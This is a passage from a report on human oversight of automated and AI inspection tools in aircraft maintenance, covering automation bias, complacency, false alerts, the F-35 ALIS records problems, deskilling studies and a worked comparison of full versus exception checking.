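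Nobody has measured how many such defects inspectors find when the defects occur at a rate of one in 5,000. An airline that assumes the detection rate from ordinary inspections still applies will probably overestimate the benefit of a full check. However, most of Spencer's inspectors recognised certain parts of the Boeing 737 as chronic problem areas and looked there expecting cracks. Such knowledge can keep inspectors attentive in a few places even when damage is rare across the aircraft.

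### When the inspector dismisses a real finding

On 13 February 2018, a fan blade broke in the right engine of United Airlines Flight 1175 as the Boeing 777 approached Hawaii. Parts of the engine's covering tore away, but the crew landed safely in Honolulu. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that metal fatigue had cracked the blade long before it broke.

The engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, had inspected the blade in 2010 and 2015 by thermal acoustic imaging. In this method, sound energy vibrates the blade, and an infrared camera records the heat produced as the faces of any crack rub together. The images from both inspections showed an indication where the crack was later found. In 2015 the inspector attributed that indication to a flaw in the paint that the process requires, and the blade went back into service.

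The method involved no AI, but the inspector's task was the same as validating a marked image. The equipment produced a true finding, the inspector rejected it, and the rejection took effect. Nobody would have predicted this from the automation bias experiments described above, because their subjects mostly trusted the machine too much. Paint flaws were a known source of harmless indications, which presumably made that explanation easy to accept. Frequent false alerts can also make it easy for people who only supervise to accept a harmless explanation.

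The NTSB attributed the error to training. Pratt & Whitney had continued to classify the method as a new and emerging technology, which allowed the company to use it without a formal training programme or certification for the inspectors. Shepherd and colleagues had already observed in 1991 that inspectors learned largely on the job, which might not be the most effective way to train them. An inspector who learns this way may never find out that an indication they dismissed was a crack, because the blade leaves the workshop and may not fail for years.

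An airline introducing AI could easily repeat Pratt & Whitney's mistake if it treats the software as a mere aid and decides that inspectors need no formal training in reading its marks. Full validation does not prevent misreadings, because it relies on inspectors to interpret the marks correctly. Supervision by exception might not have prevented the blade's failure either, since an alert would have gone to someone with the same training and the same ready explanation for the mark.

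### Whether a person and an AI do better together

People correct some of a machine's errors and introduce others, so the net effect has to be measured. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, gives the broadest answer. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

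On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding the AI improved performance when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced it when the AI was better. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that required a decision, such as an inspector's decision about each marked dent.

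A hypothetical example shows how both averages can be true. Suppose that, of 100 cracks, an inspector working alone finds 70 and a detector marks 95. When they work together, the inspector wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct marks and finds one of the five unmarked cracks. Together they find about 86, which is about 16 more than the inspector finds alone but about nine fewer than the airline would catch by acting on every mark.

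The relevant comparison depends on the airline's decision. An airline that inspects without AI can expect a gain from adding a good detector and having inspectors validate its output. One that already has such a detector and is deciding whether inspectors should be able to reject its marks has reason to worry about the second result. But acting on every mark also means acting on every false alert, which delays aircraft and leads to needless repairs. The meta-analysis combines missed defects and false alerts into overall performance, although a missed crack can do far more harm than an unnecessary ultrasonic scan.

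The experiments also differ from hangar work in ways that probably make people look worse. Many gave members of the public short tasks with no serious consequences and no information that the AI lacked, so they could not measure the benefit of knowing, for example, that a catering truck had hit the fuselage an hour earlier. The experiments cannot establish how licensed engineers would perform, although the studies of pilots and radiologists make it hard to argue that qualified people are immune.

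The best evidence in favour of checking with AI comes from a later study of professionals looking for rare cases in real clinics. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests.

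The software labelled some images as normal before the radiologist read them. If it rated an image highly suspicious, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist, but only after they had judged the image to be normal. These alerts led to the discovery of 204 cancers.

The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups were not random, although the researchers adjusted for known differences. Breast screening also produces follow-up evidence that aircraft inspection mostly lacks. Biopsies soon show whether a suspicious image was cancer, and cancer registries can reveal tumours that appear after a normal result. In aircraft inspection, such confirmation comes when someone repairs or takes apart the structure, which may be years later for a panel that both the software and the inspector have passed.

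## Do engineers notice failures when they only supervise?

An engineer who supervises by exception reviews far less than one who checks everything, but must notice failures that they aren't required to look for. Suppose an engineer supervises software that monitors the hydraulic pumps of 60 aircraft. For the first few weeks, the engineer opens every pump's pressure trend each morning and always agrees with the software. After two months, the engineer opens only the trends with alerts. Monitoring a system less because it has usually been right is called complacency, although it is also a sensible use of the engineer's time.

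The engineer then gradually loses track of the pumps. A mechanic replaces a pressure sensor, another base fits a pump from a different supplier, and the software vendor changes the alert threshold. Each change alters what a normal trend looks like. Psychologists would say the engineer has lost situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

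At 2 a.m., an alert reports low pressure on an aircraft due to leave at 6 a.m. The engineer must decide whether to order an inspection without knowing that the aircraft has a new sensor, which may simply read low. If the software had instead missed a real fault, there would have been no alert, and the engineer would have had no reason to check the trend data.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied the first of these steps in two experiments with 40 people, who operated a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated aid monitored the gauges for faults. Participants had to notice any faults the aid missed. The aid caught a constant 87.5 per cent of faults for one group and a constant 56.25 per cent for another. For a third group, it alternated between these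 rates every ten minutes.

Participants whose aid performed at a constant rate detected about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about 82 per cent for those whose aid's performance alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The changes in performance seem to have kept people watching, whereas a steady aid led them to attend to their other tasks.

In the second experiment, participants only watched the gauges. Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the aid was. An airline supervisor with no other duties may not do as well. Even the better aid in the experiment missed about two faults every ten minutes, which regularly reminded participants that it was fallible. Someone supervising inspection software that passes one cracked panel in six months would get no such reminders. The participants were also not maintenance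 engineers, so their detection rates cannot be applied directly to aircraft maintenance.

### Recovering after the automation fails

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when people have to take over. Their participants made decisions in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend an answer. The researchers compared five levels of control:

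- The person decided alone.
- The system advised, and the person decided.
- The system acted if the person agreed.
- The system acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The system acted alone.

The third level is human-in-the-loop, and the fourth is human-on-the-loop. When the expert system failed, participants had to make the decisions themselves, and those with lower situation awareness took longer. Full automation did the most harm, and the intermediate levels fell between it and manual work. The experiment is therefore more informative about these extremes than about the choice between consent and veto.

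Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness probably fell because people had switched from working out an answer to passively receiving one. When validating a proposed repair, an engineer who glances at it and clicks "accept" may be almost as passive as one who lets it take effect.

In a later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. But situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, so an airline cannot assume that automating a task always makes the supervisor less aware.

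### When automation moves from analysis to decision

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms to illustrate degrees of automation. An alarm that identifies a specific problem is more automated than a general warning light, and one that also advises on a response is more automated still.

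Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated the correlation between that ranking and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
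| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out an action. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. In a hangar, the equivalent comparison is between software that marks a dent and software that records the dent as acceptable.

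The −0.90 correlation is less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1. The calculation uses ranks, so it shows that performance fell as automation increased, but not by how much. The result is a reason to be careful when letting software make decisions, but an airline cannot use it to estimate how many defects its engineers would miss.

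The automation in these experiments also broke down completely, so participants had to do the whole task by hand. A borescope tool that passes one cracked blade and correctly assesses the other 79 gives no such sign that it has failed. The results for situation awareness may be more relevant to that kind of failure, because they include cases where people didn't notice the automation's mistakes. Those results were also more mixed. Awareness fell in five experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two.

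Onnasch and colleagues found no intermediate level of automation that brought benefits without drawbacks. They recommended keeping people at least partly involved in decisions and actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

#### Doubts about applying the results to real work

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments were unlikely to reveal one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They regard complex systems as fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. Their own simulator research with licensed nuclear plant operators did not find the expected trade-off.

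This objection has some force because aircraft maintenance is complex work done by licensed people. But a nuclear control room has a crew who train together for failures, whereas one engineer may supervise an inspection tool alone at night. The objection is a reason to test maintenance engineers for complacency rather than assume they are safe from it.

Research on driving is similarly unsettled. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some had found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on. Some had found that mental workload was similar to that of manual driving, while others had found a less suitable level. Drivers supervise a vehicle continuously and may have to react within seconds, so these studies are a weaker guide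 to maintenance than experiments in which people review separate results.

### Why most alerts about a rare fault are false

Supervisors who stop looking at routine output depend on alerts to learn of problems. When a fault is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts, because so many healthy parts can trigger one.

Suppose software assesses 100,000 pumps, of which 100 are about to fail. It detects 95 per cent of the failing pumps and wrongly raises an alert for 2 per cent of the healthy ones. That produces 95 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so only about one in 22 alerts is true.

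The chance that an alert is true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of parts with the fault, d is the share of faults that the software detects, and f is the share of healthy parts that trigger an alert. In the example, perfect detection would add only five true alerts and leave the 1,998 false ones, so the airline has to reduce f to make most alerts true.

| Setting | Failing pumps detected, of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
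| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original threshold | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Stricter threshold | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Original threshold, with an alert only after two abnormal flights in a row | 90 | 40 | 69% |

The numbers are invented, but any detector involves the same trade-off. A stricter threshold prevents many pointless inspections but misses more faults. In the calculation, waiting for a second abnormal flight works much better, but this assumes that false readings on successive flights are independent, which they are not if a faulty sensor reads low every time. The aircraft also has to make another flight with the pump in doubt, which is acceptable only if a failure would be harmless or would take long enough to develop.

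If 21 of the last 22 alerts were false, an engineer has reason to expect the next one to be false too. The engineer may then respond late, investigate superficially or stop responding. An engineer who has learned to distrust the alerts may therefore overlook a real fault, as may a complacent engineer who trusts the software too much.

Civil maintenance faces this problem now. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Boeing describes a growing emphasis on judging predictive models by both their accuracy and the actions that follow their alerts. Those actions matter because an airline that ignores an alert may never learn whether it was true. Acting on the alert may not settle the question either, because once a mechanic removes a worn pump, the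 airline can no longer find out whether it would have failed.

Another approach is to put specialists between the software and the airline. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft* describes an agreement under which the equipment maker Safran will monitor the landing gear of 13 Airbus A350s for two French airlines and send them maintenance recommendations. Specialists who see data from many aircraft may recognise a harmless pattern that an engineer at one airline would not. But the airline's engineers depend on the specialists' judgement as well as on the software. Safran developed and tested the service on more than 600,000 flights, but its announcement gave no figures for reductions in delays or downtime.

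### The F-35's unreliable grounding signals

The F-35 fighter is the best-documented case of maintainers working with a system that often wrongly reported aircraft as unfit to fly. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, developed the system, called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which combined more than 65 applications for maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and other work. The false alerts came from bad records rather than a predictive model, but maintainers faced the same decision about whether to believe them.

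Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record that includes how long the part can stay in use. Under the programme's rules, an aircraft could fly only if ALIS held a record for every such part. Auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) visited five American bases for *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), and users at all five said that records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. When this happened, ALIS signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, often when maintainers knew that the parts were safe and correctly installed.

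Of 263 spare parts that arrived at one location in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Robert Behler, also found that the military was grounding aircraft that the F-35 logistics system wrongly described as unable to fly missions, according to Air Force Times' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* (2019).

#### How people worked around ALIS

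Squadron leaders sometimes overruled the system. Users at one base reported up to 400 record problems a week during six months of 2019, and said their leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 bad or missing records. The practice varied by base and type of part. One commander told GAO that he generally required maintainers to resolve data problems before a flight, but would accept the risk in wartime.

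Overruling ALIS was not necessarily careless, because a mechanic who has just fitted a part has better evidence that it is there than a database can provide. But the missing record would have shown how many hours of use the part had left, which nobody can tell by looking at it.

Maintainers therefore kept their own records of inspection deadlines and other critical data outside ALIS. At one base, this took an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. At another, 20 people worked full time tracking ALIS problems and pressing the contractor to solve them. Some users feared they would overlook something critical in a spreadsheet. They also warned GAO that squadrons might ignore a real alert after repeatedly ignoring false ones.

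The system also kept aircraft on the ground. One base lost 16,221 hours, or 2 per cent of possible flight hours, to ALIS problems in a year. Another lost 9,262 hours, or 9 per cent, while waiting for answers to help requests, mostly about parts records. The first base's figure leaves out times when commanders flew the aircraft anyway, so it understates how often ALIS was wrong.

Nobody knew the total delay ALIS caused across the fleet, because the Pentagon recorded these delays as supply or maintenance problems. GAO had recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon measure how well ALIS performed, but more than five years later the Pentagon still had no such measures.

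#### The planned replacement

The Pentagon could not simply switch ALIS off. GAO's Diana Maurer said in Federal News Network's *Trouble with the F-35's logistics information system* (2020) that pilots also needed it to load mission data, and that maintainers could not use conventional methods instead. Squadron leaders could overrule individual alerts but could not opt out of the system.

In 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS. The successor is called the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), according to *Watchdog* (2020), an article on Military.com. Maurer said a central aim was to give the government more access to technical data that Lockheed Martin had long controlled. At the time, the programme office, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin were each pursuing a separate redesign, and GAO found no overall strategy connecting them.

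If a supplier never sent a record, new software will still lack it. Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Still Lacks Adequate Tracking of Parts, GAO Says* reports a later finding that parts records remain inaccurate and incomplete in a different F-35 system, which is used to account for government property.

The fleet's readiness has not improved either. According to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44 per cent of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021. Air Force officials attributed part of the latest fall to delayed software for new jets, scarce parts and corrosion, so these figures do not show whether replacing ALIS has helped.

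Airline engineers have less freedom than a squadron commander, who can accept a risk to complete a mission. Certifying staff must not sign the release if they know of a non-compliance that endangers flight safety, even if the system that reported it has often been wrong. But they could come to treat the system's alerts as record-keeping errors, and an engineer who believes an alert is false will not regard it as a known non-compliance.

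### Does it help to have hours instead of seconds?

Supporters of supervision can object that most of this research concerns people who had to react quickly, whereas a minute's delay hardly matters when an aircraft is parked until morning. Participants in the complacency experiments had only seconds to respond to a fault, and Endsley and Kiris measured delays in making decisions.

Time does help an engineer who has received an alert. The engineer with the low-pressure warning at 2 a.m. can read the pump's history, discover that it has a new sensor, compare the reading with another gauge and, if still in doubt, inspect the pump. The engineer can recover much of the lost situation awareness in an hour if the records are accurate and someone on the night shift can find them.

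However, engineers with spare hours will not find a fault that the software has missed unless they spend some of that time checking parts without alerts, and complacency makes them less likely to do so.

Engineers' time is also limited. In the pump example, investigating all 2,093 alerts for half an hour each would take about 1,050 hours, or 11 hours for every failing pump found. An airline could justify assigning enough people to do this for a dangerous failure, but probably not for one that only causes delays. Without enough people, engineers have to choose which alerts to investigate properly, and frequent false alerts make it tempting to choose few.

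The F-35 maintainers usually had far longer than a few seconds. Some waited months for the contractor to reply, and the delay gave squadrons a reason to fly without an answer. Engineers on the ground don't have to react in a split second, but an airline earns nothing from an aircraft while it waits. An engineer who wants to keep investigating at 5 a.m. therefore has to justify the delay with a suspicion that may well be false.

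## Do engineers keep the skill to disagree?

An engineer can overrule the software only if they can assess the blade or the pump without it. An inspector who validates every mark the software makes needs this skill to recognise a wrong one, and a supervisor needs it when an alert is doubtful or the system goes down. Engineers have so far kept the skill by doing the whole job themselves, but both arrangements give part of that job to the software.

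An engineer who has inspected blades for 20 years may get worse at it after a detector takes over the search. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about AI in lung procedures, uses "deskilling" to mean the loss of competence a person already had. An apprentice who has always worked with the detector may instead never learn to inspect without it. Practice might restore the experienced engineer's skill, but the apprentice would have to learn it from the beginning.

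### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most relevant evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, much as an inspector examines an engine with a borescope, and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI in a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's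 first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors got used to the tool.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients when working without it. The difference is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

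On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. The tool therefore seemed to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but not compared with the doctors' earlier results. An airline that tests a detector by switching it on and off from night to night could likewise overestimate its usefulness if inspectors' unaided work gets worse during the trial.

The study provides weaker evidence that doctors missed the most dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found eight cancers after AI was introduced and six before. But advanced adenomas and cancers are so uncommon that a study of this size could easily have missed a real change.

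#### Objections to the comparison

The study did not randomly assign doctors to a group that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have hurried or become tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether this happened.

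Detection also fell unevenly, by about 8 and 12 points at the two centres that had started with the highest rates but by only about 1 and 4 points at the others. Unusually high rates tend to return towards the average even when nothing else has changed, and the researchers acknowledge that this could account for part of the result.

Osmani doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. For example, a doctor used to seeing the AI's marks may wait for them even when the AI is off. A changed habit would be easier to correct than a lost skill, but that does not make a patient or an aircraft examined that day any safer.

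Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), a group of doctors and ethicists in the Netherlands, argue in a letter responding to the study that people who hand a task to a reliable tool practise the task less and turn their attention to other work. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

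### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Every doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whereas the Polish study counted those that found an adenoma, so the table's percentages can be compared only within each row.

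| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

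Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using the tool. If so, an airline that permanently withdraws a detector has less to worry about than one whose detector fails for a single night, when inspectors are still used to its marks.

But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss either. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the data are consistent with a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also lasted long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide some loss.

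The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study.

### Which skills pilots lose

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last much longer than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer retested people they had trained to fly by instruments, after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

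Airline pilots still fly, but automation handles much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different systems switched off. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course in only one of 48 cases.

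The 16 pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and works out each step. All of them had learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none still practised it. They missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they had flown the computer's route by hand during the arrival, their misses of more than 300 feet averaged 732 feet.

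The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments, such as an inaccurate altimeter, and secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify such faults. Casner and colleagues report that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with these mental tasks than with handling the aircraft. Their performance on these tasks was also related to how often their thoughts strayed from the flight while they used automation.

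This suggests that supervising a system may preserve skill if the supervisor follows its reasoning, although the study cannot prove it. The researchers tested each pilot in one day and had no earlier scores, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Pilots who were already weaker at navigation may also have been more likely to let their minds wander.

In maintenance, the results are more worrying for diagnosis than for manual work. An engineer will probably remember how to fit a pump or steer a borescope after a long break, but finding an intermittent hydraulic fault requires remembering how the system works, choosing the next test and noticing a reading that makes no sense. The pilots found similar tasks difficult, and an engineer needs the same abilities to recognise that a troubleshooting tool has identified the wrong part as faulty.

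### What licences require

Rules for pilots partly reflect this difference. Casner and colleagues note that American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone under visual flight rules, but the limit is six months for instrument flying, which demands more mental work.

Maintenance licences have a single, broader requirement. Under Part-66, engineers may generally certify work only if they have had six months of relevant maintenance experience in the preceding two years. The American rule for mechanics uses the same periods, but the FAA can also accept a mechanic it has found able to do the work. In the US, time spent supervising other mechanics counts towards the six months.

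These rules keep people who have left the trade from signing straight after they return. They do not distinguish between diagnosing faults and accepting a tool's diagnoses, so an engineer who did only the second for six months could probably still meet the requirement. An employer has to assess its certifying staff separately, and could use that assessment to test whether engineers can still work without the tool.

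### Apprentices who start with AI

Part-66 also requires newcomers to gain practical experience on a representative range of maintenance tasks. For the category B1 licence on airliners, this takes two to five years, depending on earlier training. Shepherd and colleagues observed in 1991 that inspectors learn largely on the job. When software replaces some of the thinking in that job, it also changes what they learn.

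Suppose an apprentice investigates low hydraulic pressure, and a troubleshooting tool recommends replacing a valve. The apprentice replaces it and the pressure returns to normal. They have learned how to replace the valve but not how to rule out the pump, the sensor or the wiring. If the tool later recommends the same repair on an aircraft with a faulty sensor, the apprentice may have no reason to disagree.

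Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised a similar concern about trainee doctors in a letter printed alongside the Dutch one. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that people using such tools wait for marks instead of searching systematically, which could keep trainees from learning the search patterns of the best doctors. They recommend regular training sessions with the AI switched off.

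The Norwegian trial included less experienced doctors, but it does not answer this concern because all of them had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies and they completed the trial's first phase without AI. To find out whether people fail to acquire a skill, researchers would have to compare newcomers who train with the tool from the start to newcomers who train without it.

An airline's own trial could miss the problem for the same reason. Engineers who validate a new detector this year learned to inspect before it existed. They may catch its mistakes, but that would not show that engineers who learned to inspect with the detector will catch them 15 years later.

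### What aviation professionals fear

Many people in aviation expect AI to weaken their skills, although their opinions are not evidence that it does. In September 2025, EASA released a survey that had closed in January 2024 (EASA, 2025). *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports how 231 professionals rated eight hypothetical cases for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7.

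The case about deskilling received the lowest average, 3.62. It asked respondents to imagine being an air traffic controller in 2035 who supervises an automatic system and intervenes only about once a year. The controller practises in a simulator every three months, but a cyberattack disables the system during heavy traffic. About 53 per cent of those who answered felt uncomfortable with their skills in this situation, and 32 per cent felt comfortable. EASA's summary describes aviation professionals as certain they would lose their competence, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

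Respondents did not have to be controllers, and they were asked to imagine that they had not worked with live traffic for a long time. The score therefore measures how people feel about a frightening scenario more than how well anyone would perform. Critics of the arrangement who said what would make it acceptable most often asked for regular manual practice, but the amount they suggested ranged from twice a year to half of all working time.

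In the survey's maintenance case, software analyses a drone's scan of the aircraft and gives each structure a green, amber or red light, and the engineer signs for airworthiness. The case averaged 4.36. About 49 per cent of those who answered would accept relying on the software, and 35 per cent would not. Opponents mentioned deskilling and the loss of practical experience, but were more concerned about who would be responsible for the software's mistakes. One respondent objected that turning a person into "a monitoring machine" makes that person useless.

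### How much practice each arrangement gives

Suppose an inspector used to examine 10,000 blades a year without AI. In a human-in-the-loop system with a full check, the inspector still looks at all 10,000, but the software's marks are already on the screen. The inspector gets plenty of practice in confirming or rejecting marks, but much less in finding damage. The inspector practises the whole judgement only if the software hides its marks until the inspector has recorded an answer.

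Under human-on-the-loop, the software might refer 200 doubtful blades to an inspector and accept the other 9,800. Those 200 may teach the inspector more than the routine ones would. But someone who sees only doubtful blades can gradually forget how much ordinary blades vary, and gets almost no practice in searching an unmarked blade. In the FAA's hangar experiment, inspectors missed most cracks because they never stopped to look at them, so searching is the most important skill for them to keep.

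These are predictions from how people practise, and none of the studies above compared how the two arrangements affect skill. Casner and colleagues come closest to testing long-term supervision, but they studied only pilots and had no group that had validated each step. The studies also did not test whether judging first preserves skill. The pathology experts in Rosbach's experiment made their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice, but the experiment measured whether they followed the advice, not whether they could still work without it months later.

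Occasional work without the tool may not be enough to keep the skill. After AI arrived in the Polish centres, the doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations (648 of 1,382) without it. If the fall in detection was real, this unaided work did not prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practising without AI and having hospitals measure performance with and without it separately. An airline would need both figures to know whether its practice sessions were working. To get them, it would have to include parts with known damage, because ordinary inspections contain too few defects to reveal a decline.

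## Matching the amount of checking to the risk

An airline can use different arrangements for different tasks. It can require inspectors to examine every blade of a turbine stage but have software monitor filters for blockages, with people reviewing only the cases it flags. Under this third position, the amount of human checking for each task depends on how much harm a missed defect could do and how well the tool has performed at that task.

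In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA asks for assurance in proportion to both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system, but it does not specify how many images a person should open. An airline can work that out only if it knows how much damage its tool flags and how much its inspectors find.

### An illustrative comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 images, 100 show damage. A tool marks 95 of the damaged images and 495 clean ones, which leaves 9,410 unmarked images, five of them damaged. With full checking, the inspector examines all 10,000. With exception checking, the inspector examines the 590 marked images and a random 5 per cent of the rest, about 1,060 in total.

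Let d be the chance that the inspector confirms a mark on real damage, and c the chance that the inspector finds damage in an unmarked image they examine. Both may differ between the arrangements, so the subscript 1 stands for full checking and 2 for exception checking. The expected number of damaged images that escape is:

- **Full checking:** 95(1 − d₁) + 5(1 − c₁)
- **Exception checking:** 95(1 − d₂) + 5(1 − 0.05c₂)

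The factor of 0.05 is there because an unmarked image has only a 5 per cent chance of entering the sample.

Suppose c₁ is 0.4 and c₂ is higher, at 0.6, because an inspector with far fewer images may look at each more carefully. On average, full checking then finds two of the five unmarked defects, while exception checking finds 0.15. To break even, exception checking must find 1.85 more of the 95 marked defects than full checking does, so d₂ must exceed d₁ by 1.85/95, or about 1.9 percentage points.

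If the tool marks only 80 of the 100 damaged images, the required gain rises to about 9 percentage points. The table gives the number of damaged images that escape when d₁ is 90 per cent.

| Damaged images marked by the tool | Full checking | Exception checking, d₂ = 90% | Exception checking, d₂ = 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 of 100 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| 80 of 100 | 20.0 | 27.4 | 23.4 |

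With the weaker tool, exception checking may be unable to match full checking. If inspectors confirm more than about 91 per cent of correct marks under full checking, exception checking would fall short even if they confirmed every mark.

Whether a gain of 1.9 points is realistic depends largely on what the airline does with the time it saves. If the inspector keeps the same hours, they can spend about nine times as long on each image. If the airline cuts the hours in proportion, the inspector has no more time per image than before, so d₂ may be no higher than d₁, in which case about two more defects escape. An airline that buys the tool to save labour will be tempted to cut the hours.

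The airline also has to measure the tool's detection rate on its own aircraft, with its own cameras. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of AI for breast screening, puts average accuracy at about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it predicts a range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new setting, so it advises every screening programme to test the software locally.

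### When the person and the tool miss the same damage

The case for full checking depends on c₁, the inspector's chance of finding damage the tool has missed. An inspector who finds 70 per cent of all damage when working alone may find a smaller share of what the tool misses, because dirt, poor light or an awkward camera angle can hide a crack from both.

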